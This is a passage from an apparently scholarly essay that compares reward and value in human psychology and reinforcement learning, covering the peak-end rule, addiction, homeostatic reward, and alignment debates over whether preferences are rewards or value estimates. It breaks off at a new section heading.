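|---|---|---|---|
| Instant utility | How good or bad a moment feels | Reward | People may have goals other than feeling good |
| Total utility | Instant utility added up over an episode | Return with γ = 1 | Many people discount the future |
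| Remembered utility | How good or bad an episode seems afterward | Stored value | It mostly ignores how long the episode lasted |
| Predicted utility | How someone expects an outcome to feel | Value | It covers only feelings |
| Decision utility | How much an outcome weighs in choices | Subjective value | It also includes impulses that the person would reject on reflection |

Remembered utility is the worst fit, as an experiment with cold water shows. Thirty-two people put one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they put the other hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C, which is still unpleasant. The longer trial therefore contained all the pain of the shorter one, plus more. When the participants had to choose which trial to repeat, 69% picked the longer one.

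For 21 of the participants, pain fell noticeably during the last 30 seconds, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a 14-point scale, and 17 of them chose the longer trial. Of the 11 who felt little improvement, only 5 chose it. Kahneman and colleagues explain this with the peak-end rule, under which people judge an episode by averaging its worst (or best) moment with its last. If the pain peaked at 60 seconds, the average would be 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one. Most participants knew which trial had lasted longer, and people choosing between written descriptions of such trials almost always pick the shorter.

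A temporal-difference learner without discounting (γ = 1) would eventually count every second of pain and prefer the short trial. Remembered utility guides choices as a stored value does, but people apparently form it by a different rule. Participants in the experiment passively endured a brief episode, so it doesn't show that people remember a marriage or a career this way.

Adding up instant utilities assumes, among other things, that each period contributes separately to the total and that its timing doesn't matter. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, raises philosophical problems with both assumptions. For example, a long walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the measure of each moment's pleasure must already include such effects, much as a state in a Markov decision process must include everything relevant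 about the past. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) accepts that this could work in principle but argues that episodes that meet the requirements may be hard to find.

### Mistaken forecasts of feelings

People also mispredict how much they will enjoy things. Psychologists call these predictions affective forecasts. In two experiments that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people had the same ice cream, low-fat yogurt or music repeatedly for a week, and they couldn't predict how their liking for it would change. Most people are surprised to learn that people with paraplegia aren't always miserable and that lottery winners aren't especially happy.

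One likely reason people overestimate how bad it would be to live with paralysis is that they imagine the change and not the life that follows. Becoming paralyzed is a catastrophe, but someone who has been paralyzed for years has had time to adapt and spends much of the day thinking about other things. In reinforcement learning terms, these people's value estimate is wrong because they assume the reward of the first few days will continue for years. Someone who turned down a job in a wheelchair-accessible town because they dreaded ever needing a wheelchair would be acting on that estimate, and their choice would be little evidence of how life with paralysis feels.

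### Addiction

Mistaken forecasts can explain why somebody tries a drug that disappoints them, but not so easily why people keep taking a drug they no longer enjoy and sincerely want to quit. According to Robinson and Berridge's incentive-sensitization theory, repeated doses make the dopamine system of susceptible people overreact to the drug and to anything associated with it. This overreaction can persist for years after the last dose. Because dopamine drives "wanting" and not "liking", the urge grows even if the pleasure stays the same or fades.

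The most striking evidence they cite comes from cocaine users who could press one button for saline or another for a very low dose of cocaine. The dose produced no detectable change in heart function and no feeling that the users could report. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. A similar study found the same with morphine. These people were pursuing a drug without feeling pleasure or knowingly expecting any. But an unconscious stored value could also explain their choices, so the result is stronger evidence that desire can occur without felt pleasure than it is for the whole theory.

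An older explanation is that people start taking drugs for pleasure and keep taking them to escape withdrawal. If so, desire and reward need not diverge in addiction, because relief from misery is itself rewarding. Terry Robinson and Berridge agree that escaping withdrawal motivates many users, but they point out that cocaine causes fairly mild withdrawal and that people often relapse months after withdrawal ends.

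Others think that drug use becomes a habit, which a cue can trigger without the person valuing the outcome. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking, and the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking as he said it. Habit explains this kind of absent-minded relapse well, but it is a weaker explanation for the ingenuity that people often need to find money and a dealer.

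The urge may also be ordinary but the brain less able to restrain it. Robinson and Berridge accept impaired restraint as a contributing cause. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* (2026) calls their theory "useful, but incomplete" because it neglects how people respond to frustration while seeking drugs. Some researchers also argue that opioid addiction doesn't depend on the dopamine system in the way the theory requires. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026), Robinson and Berridge maintain that the theory does cover it. There is good evidence that desire can grow without pleasure, but it is still unclear how much of addiction this explains.

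### Why two terms may be too few

*Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility ('liking') and decision utility ('wanting')* matches Kahneman's terms with Berridge's in its title. The match works for a person who gives in to a craving, but it fails when someone craves a cigarette, expects little pleasure from it, and turns it down because she has decided to quit, since her decision goes against the "wanting".

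Berridge therefore distinguishes "wanting" from ordinary, cognitive wanting, which rests on memories and on beliefs about what an action will lead to, and is close to subjective value. The two kinds of wanting usually go together, but "wanting" depends much more on what is in front of a person. In Walter Mischel's experiments, children could have one marshmallow now or two if they waited, and they found waiting much harder when they could see a marshmallow. Seeing it didn't change how marshmallows taste or how many the child would get by waiting, so a correct estimate of value would have stayed the same.

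The salt-deficient rats' sudden desire led them toward the salt they needed, even though everything they had learned about its taste should have kept them away. This counts against keeping to two terms by treating cue-driven desire as a second, less reliable estimate of value, although that approach seems reasonable for the marshmallow and the cigarette.

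## Where basic rewards come from, and whether learned values can become rewards

A programmer can use the score as the reward when training a computer to play a video game, or subtract points when a self-driving car breaks traffic laws. Nobody defines rewards for an animal this way, so its brain has to work out how good an apple's taste, smell and texture are. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this the "reward paradox". The same hamburger is worth a lot to someone hungry and much less to a vegetarian or to someone nervous before an exam, so its worth can't be a fixed property. If the brain produces its own rewards, it might also change them, which would blur the line between reward and value.

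### Innate circuits

The simplest answer is that evolution built basic rewards in. In a theory described in the magazine Asterisk, Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into a part that learns, which includes the cortex and striatum, and a mostly hardwired "steering" part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering part provides rewards for such things as food, warmth, play and company. Some direct evidence for the social rewards comes from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and drive mice to seek other mice.

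Hardwired circuits can't contain the concept of an admired colleague, yet making a mistake in front of one feels bad. Byrnes suggests that parts of the learning system predict what the steering circuits are about to do, and that those circuits then use the predictions. If so, even a basic reward can depend on something learned. The details of the theory are largely untested, but songbirds show that such dependence is possible. A young bird memorizes an adult's song and practices it thousands of times, while its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the memorized version. The urge to copy is innate, but which sounds count as success depends on the adult the bird heard.

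### Reward as the reduction of a need

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that an outcome is rewarding because it reduces a bodily need. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn this idea into a formula. The body has a set of variables *h*, such as water and glucose, and each has an ideal level, or setpoint, *h\**. Drive, *D*, measures how far the body is from all its setpoints, and reward is the amount by which an outcome lowers it:

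$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

The constants *n* and *m* determine how quickly drive grows as the body gets further from its setpoints. Suppose *n* is 4, *m* is 2, and each drink supplies one unit of water. If an animal is 3 units short of water but needs nothing else, its drive is the square of that shortage.

| Drink | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
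|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Each drink of the same size is less rewarding than the last, and the fourth is unpleasant because it takes the animal past its setpoint. Another unmet need reduces the reward further. If the animal is also 3 units short of food, the first drink lowers its drive from about 12.7 to 9.8, so the reward is 2.9 instead of 5. This fits the finding that hunger suppresses sexual behavior. The formula would also explain why salt became attractive to the salt-deficient rats, since under the formula salt is rewarding below the setpoint and punishing above it.

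An animal that maximizes these rewards also keeps its body stable, provided that it discounts the future. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for continuous time, and for separate steps the proof takes one line. Write D₀ for the drive at the start:

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = \frac{D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t D_t}{\gamma}$$

The animal can't change D₀, so it can increase its return only by reducing its total discounted need. Without discounting, every route to the setpoint gives the same return. An animal that let its water shortage grow from 3 units to 5 before drinking its fill would get rewards of −16 and then 25, for a total of 9, the same as if it drank at once. With γ at 0.9, the detour returns only 6.5.

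Digestion is slow, but food is rewarding as soon as it reaches the tongue. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the brain uses taste to estimate how much the food will benefit the body, and calculates reward from that estimate. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that put the same amount straight into the stomach, even though water quenched their thirst by either route. On this account, saccharin is rewarding because the brain wrongly takes its sweetness as a sign of calories. The pleasure of a sweet taste would then be both a reward and a prediction that can be wrong.

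But need and reward can differ. Animals go on eating after an experimenter has put food into their stomachs. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Balleine then let some of them eat their fill and tested all of them with a lever that no longer produced food. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. They stopped only when pressing produced food again and they could experience eating it while full. By the formula, food was worth little to them from the start of the test, so they must have been acting on an out-of-date estimate of their own reward.

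### Curiosity and chosen goals

Monkeys will work on mechanical puzzles for hours without being fed, and hungry rats sometimes explore a new space instead of eating. Singh, Lewis and colleagues argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that animals don't explore merely because exploring has led to food. Children start exploring very soon after birth, before they could have learned such a connection. Exploring also keeps its appeal when it never leads to food, whereas a learned cue for food loses its appeal if the food stops coming.

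Engineers imitate curiosity by giving a machine a bonus reward for anything new or surprising, but the machine may then watch television static forever, since static is always surprising. One remedy is to reward learning progress, meaning improvement in the machine's predictions, because static never becomes easier to predict. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell instead treat the agent's knowledge as part of its state, so information has value because of what the agent can do with it later, and curiosity is a means to later reward. A baby shaking a rattle presumably doesn't calculate how useful the information will be, so the baby's interest could still be a reward in itself.

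Rigoli suggests that curiosity may be acquired rather than innate, because a toy is exciting only while it is new. This seems to confuse an interest in new things with knowledge of which things are new. A child can be born with the interest and still have to acquire the knowledge, just as a songbird has to hear a song before it can copy it.

Juechems and Summerfield extend the idea of a setpoint to goals that people choose for themselves. A student can't compare every life she might lead, so she settles on becoming a lawyer, and whatever brings her closer to that goal becomes rewarding, including an evening of study. The behavior of taxi drivers in New York fits this idea well. They tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on busy days when another hour would have paid unusually well.

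In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, people stocked a virtual zoo and earned money based on their number of lions or elephants, whichever was smaller. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, tracked how much each choice evened out the two numbers, regardless of how many animals the zoo had. But a more balanced zoo also earned people more money, so the activity might have reflected progress toward money rather than a reward for balance itself.

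The theory also doesn't explain where the goals come from. If reward is progress toward a goal, it would be circular to say that the student chose the goal for its reward. Juechems and Summerfield mention the influence of friends and advertising, but admit that "we do not know how goals are computed".

### Why evolution would reward useful steps

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, ask which reward function would make a learning animal most successful. They separate reward from fitness, *F*, which stands for reproductive success. An agent with reward function *r* spends its life, *h*, learning in an environment drawn at random. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest fitness on average:

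$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}[F(h)]$$

Rewarding only fitness isn't always the best way to increase an agent's fitness. One simulation placed an agent on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating raised its fitness and drinking didn't, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions tested, every one that produced more fitness than the best fitness-only reward also penalized thirst. The best penalty was small, about 0.04. Larger penalties kept the agent near the water for so long that it didn't eat enough.

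In another simulation, the agent had to open boxes to get food, but the boxes were empty for the first half of its life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized hunger less when a box was half open. The agent therefore kept opening empty boxes, and had already learned to open them when the food appeared.

The largest effect came from a simulation in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. It couldn't see a worm before reaching it, and each time it ate one, another appeared in a different corridor. The bird planned as if its current observation contained all the relevant information, so it kept expecting worms where it had found them before.

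| Reward function | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (the bird moves at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus actions it hasn't tried recently | 408.7 |

The best reward function gave almost seven times as much weight to trying neglected actions as to eating. This helped because the bird was a poor planner. Singh and colleagues note that an agent with unlimited time and a suitable learning method could do as well as possible if rewarded only for fitness. Sorg, Singh and Lewis similarly argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a designer can get better results from a limited artificial agent by giving it rewards that differ from the designer's own goals.

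So drinking can be a reward for an animal even though, in evolutionary terms, it is only a means to reproduction. In the simulations, the reward function encoded what was true in every environment, such as that water helps, and the agent's learned values encoded what was true only in its own, such as where the water was. A taste for sugar helped Alice's ancestors survive, but that doesn't make her pleasure in ice cream any less basic to her. An assistant that treated that pleasure as a mere means would be serving the goal of reproduction rather than hers.

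The simulations show that selection can favor such rewards, but not that thirst or curiosity arose this way. The researchers chose the environments, the measure of fitness and the features a reward function could use. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that anyone who traces rewards to evolution needs a formal account of how evolution produces them.

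### Can a means become an end?

Rigoli argues that people and animals also acquire new rewards during their lives. One route is conditioned reinforcement. If a light regularly comes before food, a rat will later press a lever just to turn on the light. But the rat may still be hoping for food, so this doesn't show that it wants the light for its own sake.

In 2005 John Parkinson and colleagues tested this with the outcome-devaluation method. Rats first learned that a cue came before sugar water, and then that sugar water made them sick. They still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself.

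That conclusion goes too far. The experiment is evidence against the idea that the rats pressed because they thought ahead to the sugar water and wanted it. But a stored value would produce the same result. The cue's value would stay high until the rats encountered the cue again, like the light's value after the juice went sour. The cue's appearance would then cause a positive prediction error and strengthen pressing, even though the reward for the cue itself was 0.

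Rigoli anticipates this objection and replies that it is too strict, because a learned reward function would have to be built from stored values. He says that once a rat uses the cue's stored value to plan, that value has entered its reward function. But a chess player who calculates five moves ahead and then judges the resulting position also ends a plan with a stored value, and nobody would say that the player now wants that position for its own sake.

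Repeated exposure can help distinguish the two possibilities. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a rat that can press for the cue.

| | Food turns disgusting, cue not yet seen again | Cue then appears many times without food |
|---|---|---|
| The rat plans to get food | Doesn't press | Doesn't press |
| The cue has a stored value | Presses | Gradually stops |
| The cue is a new reward | Presses | Keeps pressing |

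According to Rigoli, conditioned reinforcers lose their power when the original reward stops coming. This suggests that most of them are stored predictions, but it isn't conclusive, because an animal can also tire of a real reward. In related experiments, faded responses returned when the animal met the cue in a different place or after some time, so the original learning had survived. Nobody has properly tested whether conditioned reinforcers recover in this way.

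Imitation is the other route. In 2008 Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek gave children aged three to five a plastic disc for each correct answer, which did not improve their performance. After the children watched other children receive discs, they did better when they went back to earning discs themselves. Nobody had ever exchanged the discs for anything, so Rigoli considers studies like this the best evidence that people can adopt a goal simply by seeing others pursue it.

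The children might still have guessed that the discs were good for something, or wanted them to be like the others. A child who sees adults hand out discs for correct answers has some reason to think the discs are useful. A stronger test would let the children find out on their own, over many days, that the discs bought nothing and impressed nobody, and then see whether the children still worked to get them.

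### If the boundary moves over a lifetime

Some means plausibly become ends. Someone may take up running to lose weight and still run years later, when weight is no longer a concern. Rigoli suggests this would save effort, because a person who wants something nearly always useful for its own sake doesn't have to work out each time what it will lead to. This would be the same advantage the simulated agents got from a dislike of thirst, except that the person would have acquired the reward in one lifetime.

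If so, whether something is a reward depends partly on the period we consider. A value that changes over decades is effectively fixed for someone deciding what to do this afternoon. Studies of ethical values suggest that people acquire most of them by the end of adolescence and largely keep them. An adult's commitment to generosity may have begun as a way to win a parent's approval, but that doesn't show that the adult still wants approval. Rigoli acknowledges that it is unknown whether conditioned reinforcement can produce anything as abstract as a commitment to generosity.

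Long persistence isn't proof of a new reward either, because people sometimes never encounter the evidence that would correct their predictions. Someone who has avoided dogs since being bitten as a child may still expect every dog to bite. They might enjoy being near a friendly dog, but they never stay long enough to find out.

If the boundary between reward and value can move, an answer that Alice's assistant once got right can become wrong. Suppose she did start eating vegetables only for her health, but came to love them over ten years. A healthier ice cream would have been a good substitute at the start, but now it would take away something she enjoys. The assistant couldn't detect this change from her choices, because she would have been eating vegetables the whole time.

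## Whether a person's preferences, emotions and values are rewards or predictions

Before Alice's assistant can do what she wants, its designers have to decide which fact about her counts as what she wants. It could be the pleasure she gets from food, her current estimate of what vegetables will do for her, or something that neither reflects. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act on what people want, have defended each answer.

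### Values as feelings attached to ideas

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, objects that the usual view in economics, that people want what they choose, leaves out the reasons for a choice. In the Less Is More task, a child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and gets the treats from the tray she doesn't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five, even though they understand the rule. An observer who went only by their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

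Past choices also give little guidance when the world changes. American law once gave landowners everything above their land, to an indefinite height. When airplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, presumably because this made air travel possible and took very little from landowners. An AI that knew only that people wanted to own the air above their land couldn't have worked this out.

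Sotala proposes that human values are concepts covering situations in which a person has received rewards. On this view, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with a concept, which psychologists call affect, holds at least part of the brain's value function. His evidence is that these feelings, as value estimates should, change with the body's state and spread backward from an event to whatever leads up to it. Someone who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any occasion when a friend might suggest going. Temporal-difference learning spreads a negative value backward in the same way.

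This evidence fits the proposal, but a separate estimate of value could be causing both the feeling and the choice. Sotala also accepts that people can "want" things without "liking" them, so affect probably doesn't encode the whole value function. He concentrates on "liking" because a compulsion that a person doesn't enjoy seems a poor guide to what matters to them. This is a judgment about which motives an AI should help satisfy, and he calls it a preliminary conjecture.

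His definition also says that people come to value these concepts for their own sake, which a value function can't explain by itself. He distinguishes intrinsic values, which survive the loss of the original reward, from instrumental ones, which don't. But a stored prediction can also outlast its reward for a while, as when the rats pressed for a cue after the sugar water had made them sick.

### Preferences as the output of a critic

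Seth Herd's post *Human preferences as RL critic values* makes the bolder claim that nearly everything we call a preference is the output of the brain's critic. Herd suggests that when a woman says she values freedom, her concept of freedom triggers dopamine, much as a light does in a monkey that has learned to expect juice after it. A programmer's wish to finish one small function would also be an output of the critic, but useful in fewer situations.

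Herd's evidence is indirect, and he acknowledges that nobody has direct data on abstract ideas. Brain scans show similar activity when people receive money and when they receive social approval. Monkeys' dopamine neurons respond when the monkeys are about to find out how much water they will get, even though finding out doesn't change the amount. Herd's claim about dopamine also needs correcting, because a burst marks a *rise* in expected value. Someone who has cherished freedom for decades may get no burst from thinking about it, but that wouldn't mean they value it less.

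A critic that responds to ideas also risks making daydreams as rewarding as the real thing. One commenter doubted that such a system could avoid short-circuiting itself. Herd answered that someone who spends the afternoon imagining fresh meat will be very hungry by evening, so the critic learns not to value imagining it. He thinks the same could happen with freedom if a person lost their job and their money after months of arguing about it online. This explanation works well for meat but is harder to apply to someone who goes to prison for her politics and comes out more committed than before.

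### The argument about heroin

The objection about heroin began a longer exchange under the post, and it is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose the high is worth 10, the life that follows is worth −50, and γ is 0.9:

$$Q(\text{take heroin}) = 10 + 0.9 \times (-50) = -35$$

The reader first argued that the critic trains the actor, but a person doesn't necessarily plan to get whatever would excite the critic, such as heroin. Herd initially took this to be about habits and reflexes, such as blinking when something flies at your eye. He then added that a person who refuses heroin is already taking into account how it would ruin their life.

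The reader answered that avoiding heroin is learned behavior. The critic shaped it over a lifetime, though it contradicts how the critic would respond if the reader tried the drug. Someone who isolated the reward circuitry from the rest of the brain would find that it scored heroin highly, but they would miss that this person doesn't want heroin, because that preference is in the actor. If the reader became an addict and started to value heroin, that change would also be in the actor.

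Herd largely agreed, though he thought the information would be in both places. He added that the outcome depends on what comes to mind. If someone doesn't think of the consequences, they decide based on a prediction that heroin will feel wonderful. If they think of withdrawal and degradation, the critic scores those too, and the total is roughly the sum of the scores.

The reader is right that reward circuitry alone isn't enough. In the example, you can't infer the −50 from the 10, because the −50 depends on what the person believes about addiction and on the life they would lose. Herd's reply shows that refusing heroin is compatible with preferences being value estimates, but not that an estimate produces the refusal, since a person with a firm habit of turning down drugs would refuse too. Part of the disagreement also comes from using "critic" differently. The reader mostly uses it for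 the circuitry that would react to the drug, while Herd uses it for the system that forecasts.

Shard theory develops the reader's view in more detail. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner think values are influences on decisions. Rewards form these influences, and particular contexts activate them. When a friend's smile is rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. Eventually the person has a lasting tendency to seek out friends. This tendency needn't include a prediction of future smiles. Likewise, an aversion to heroin wouldn't have to be a prediction.

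One way to compare the two accounts is to imagine heroin that is free, pure and harmless, with no withdrawal. For someone who believed the heroin was like this, the −50 would shrink toward zero, and on Herd's account they should become willing to take it after thinking it through. Many people would probably still refuse. They might be acting on a stored value that hasn't been updated with the new facts, or they might not want that life however good it felt.

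### Aiming at the reward function itself

Harmless heroin resembles the Experience Machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives people simulated experiences in place of a real life. Many philosophers think life in it wouldn't be good. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin uses the machine to test whether AI systems should aim at people's reward functions. He accepts a target only if a life that scores highly on it is good for the person who lives it.

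Butlin uses "reward function" to mean an innate disposition to treat certain things as good or bad when learning what to value. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact are treated as good, and injury and illness as bad. Books, sports and particular friendships aren't rewards in this sense, because people have to learn to value them. Butlin counts even ice cream as something people learn to value, so the innate reward for Alice would presumably be something more like sweetness.

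Reward is an attractive target because it is the most fundamental one. People learn all their other values from it, and would have learned different ones in different circumstances. A life high in reward would have plenty of food, good relationships and little pain. Butlin thinks knowledge and achievement are the goods most likely to be missing from such a life, but if progress in learning is itself rewarding, it would include much of both.

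He also gives reasons for pessimism. People may have several learning systems with different reward functions, or none that fits the theory. Pleasure may be the reward itself, in which case a pleasant enough simulation would score very well. Andrew Barto has argued that the "agent" of reinforcement learning corresponds to something inside the mind, which receives its reward signals from the rest of the brain. If so, someone could have a high-reward life through brain stimulation alone. Better neuroscience wouldn't remove this last problem, because a more exact description of the reward function would make it easier for an AI to find the stimulation that satisfied it.

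### Valence, desires and what lies behind reward

In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, Steve Byrnes describes a signal called "valence" that combines reward and value. It is how motivating a thought is, all things considered. Suppose it occurs to you to open the window. If the thought has positive valence, it stays and you may get up. If the valence is negative, your brain drops the thought and looks for another. Innate circuits can set valence directly, as they do with pain. Valence can also depend on what a person expects, so a hungry person finds the thought of walking to get candy appealing because of the candy.

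Valence belongs to a thought rather than an action. Going to the gym may appeal to you when you think of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, and put you off when you think of it as a trip to somewhere loud, cold and smelly. An assistant that asked whether you wanted to go could get different answers by describing the trip differently, even if your rewards and factual beliefs stayed the same. Byrnes says it should feel almost tautological that people do something exactly when the thought of doing it has positive valence. That makes "valence" a convenient name for whatever motivates people, but it also means no choice could count as evidence against the claim.

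Valence can still be mistaken. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes says that ideally, the valence a brain-like AI assigns to an imagined plan would accurately reflect the innate drives the plan would trigger. In the terms used here, the estimate would match the rewards.

Wentworth and Lorell argue in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* that reward is evidence about a person's values. People often say that they thought they wanted something until they tried it. They sound like they are correcting a belief, which suggests that people hold beliefs about their own values and can be wrong about them.

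Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. A diner enjoys it and concludes that escamoles are good. When somebody tells her they are ant larvae, she feels disgusted and lowers her opinion. Then she hears they are very healthy and raises it again. This step involves no reward, since she already believed that health matters. Finally, she reflects that her built-in aversion to putting insects in her mouth would have caused the disgust whatever her values were, so she partly reverses the earlier downgrade.

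Statisticians call this last step explaining away. Suppose she first thinks there is a 50% chance that she really objects to eating larvae. If she would feel disgust 90% of the time with a real objection and 10% of the time without one, then feeling it raises the chance to 90%. But if the built-in aversion would cause disgust 80% of the time even without a real objection, the chance rises only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%.

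In *What is the alignment problem*, Wentworth extends this to values in general. If a person keeps getting rewards around sports cars, and nothing else they value explains those rewards, their brain comes to model sports cars as valuable. He presents this as a rough model that experiments could test.

It is harder to say what would make such a belief true. Three days of pain settle whether the toothache patient was right to stay at home, but nothing comparable settles what a sadist values if he feels good whenever he hurts somebody yet avoids doing it. A reader raised this case in *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* and suggested that hurting people might be one of the sadist's values, traded off against others. The reply was that the post didn't quite mean trade-offs. On the explaining-away view, the sadist can dismiss his pleasure as a quirk of his wiring. But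 he could dismiss his guilt in the same way, and the rewards alone don't show which is the quirk.

In the comments on *What is the alignment problem*, Byrnes objects that Wentworth has defined desires, not values. Someone who stays in bed past the alarm desires the soft pillow, but she would probably say that staying there doesn't fit her values. Byrnes counts something as a value only if it is motivating in itself and also when you picture yourself as the person doing it. Wentworth replies that this second check matters most when rewards seem misleading, as with heroin, and that even scratching an itchy nose is a value, though a small one. Another commenter thinks the sleeper has two conflicting values, and points out that she would be keen to fix things if someone replaced her pillow with a log.

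Byrnes draws a distinction that a designer could use, whoever is right about the word. He wouldn't mind if an AI stopped his nose from itching instead of scratching it, but if he wanted children, he would mind very much if an AI removed that desire instead of fulfilling it. Fulfilling a desire and removing it both end the frustration, so an AI that only minimized frustration would treat them as equivalent. This distinction relies on what people say about themselves, and they may say what sounds admirable. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, also thinks that neither reward nor expected value fully accounts for a person's values.

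### Emotions as forecasts and as rewards

In a November 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, what corresponds to emotions in machine learning. Sutskever answered, "It should be some kind of a value function thing". A chess player who loses a piece knows that something has gone wrong without playing to the end, and Sutskever thinks emotions may give people a similar early assessment.

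Sutskever had in mind a man he had read about, who stopped feeling any emotion after brain damage. The man stayed articulate and did fine on tests and small puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Later in the interview, Sutskever put the idea more cautiously, saying that emotions may modulate the human value function in a way that evolution has hardcoded.

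The case is weaker evidence than it sounds. Sutskever told it from memory and didn't name the patient. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* raises the possibilities that the man had kept some emotion and that the injury had also damaged his thinking. Even if he lost only his emotions, the case doesn't show that emotions are value estimates. If emotions were rewards, a man without them would be just as indecisive, because he could imagine wearing each pair of socks and still not prefer any of them.

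Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s second interview with Ilya Sutskever*, thinks that emotions make sense as value functions, though they carry more information than a single number, and that they also serve as training rewards. Sotala describes an experiment in which an artificial agent learned by using simple simulated emotions, which rated its progress, as rewards. It learned faster than an agent that got feedback only on reaching the goal.

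An emotion can be both a prediction and a reward. Fear of a dog depends on a prediction that it might bite, but the fear is also unpleasant as it happens, so someone may take a longer route home just to avoid feeling afraid. An assistant that saw the detour couldn't tell whether the person was avoiding the bite or the fear. If it was the fear, getting to know the dog safely might help them more than finding a better route.

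Philosophers have a related dispute about the content of pleasant and unpleasant feelings. In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) uses "valence" for how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, which isn't what Byrnes means by it. Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward argue that a pleasant experience contains the command "more of me!" and an unpleasant one "less of me!". Carruthers thinks valence instead represents things as good or bad, roughly as a glance gives an impression of how many people are in a room.

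He argues that valence doesn't need to include a command, because information about what is good for the organism is enough to explain how valence guides choice and learning. He also argues that commands should involve brain areas that plan movement, but valence signals appear mainly elsewhere, including in the orbitofrontal cortex. Finally, if horror carried the command "less of me!", people should look away from a gruesome accident, yet it holds their attention. This last argument is the weakest, since curiosity could keep people looking even while horror made them want to look away.

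Carruthers doesn't decide between reward and prediction, though. By "value" he means adaptive value, which covers things evolution made rewarding and things people have learned to associate with them. In his account, valence acts like a reward when an apple tastes better than expected and the brain raises its stored value for apples, and like a value estimate when someone imagines several options and picks the one that feels best. Beliefs can even change the taste itself, as people enjoy a wine more when they expect it to be good.

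His view matters for the Experience Machine. If pleasure is a command to prolong an experience, brain stimulation fulfils it perfectly, but if pleasure represents something in the world as good, stimulation gives people a false impression. Making these impressions accurate would also be a problem for an AI, because they represent adaptive value. Sutskever remarks that hunger guides people badly now that food is abundant. An AI could correct that error for the sake of someone's health, but if it corrected every departure from adaptive value, it would be serving reproduction.

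### Which quantity an AI should serve

An assistant that served a person's basic rewards might not give them heroin. If it added up rewards over a whole life, the −50 would count against the drug, as it does in Herd's account. The danger is that a more capable assistant could remove the consequences by supplying the drug safely or stimulating the brain directly. The total reward would then be high, but the person might still reject the outcome.

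An assistant that served people's current value estimates would respect that refusal, but it would also act on their factual mistakes. If the toothache patient thought the tooth would probably settle overnight, the assistant would cancel the dental appointment. Such mistakes may be common, since Wentworth says that people are "frequently and egregiously wrong" even about their own values.

Sotala suggests a compromise in which an AI would first learn what a person finds rewarding and how they feel about various concepts, then use this to rank possible outcomes. If it was unsure about an outcome, it would estimate how much reward the person would get from living that way and how they would then come to value it. This would correct the mistake about the tooth. But with heroin, the AI might predict that the person would become addicted and come to value the drug. To prevent the AI from rewriting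 people's minds to raise their rewards, Sotala would have it check whether each action is acceptable under their present values before taking it. This check could also rule out supplying heroin, but it brings back the original difficulty, because present values depend partly on false beliefs.

The assistant could instead tell people the facts and let them reconsider. That would probably be enough to persuade the patient with the toothache to get treatment, but it helps less when someone understands how the Experience Machine works and still refuses it. The assistant's designers would have to decide whether she underestimates how good it would feel or wants something other than good feelings. They would be serving rewards again if they treated every such refusal as a forecasting error, but accepting every refusal as final would leave the toothache untreated.

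## Why choices alone do not show what is rewarding

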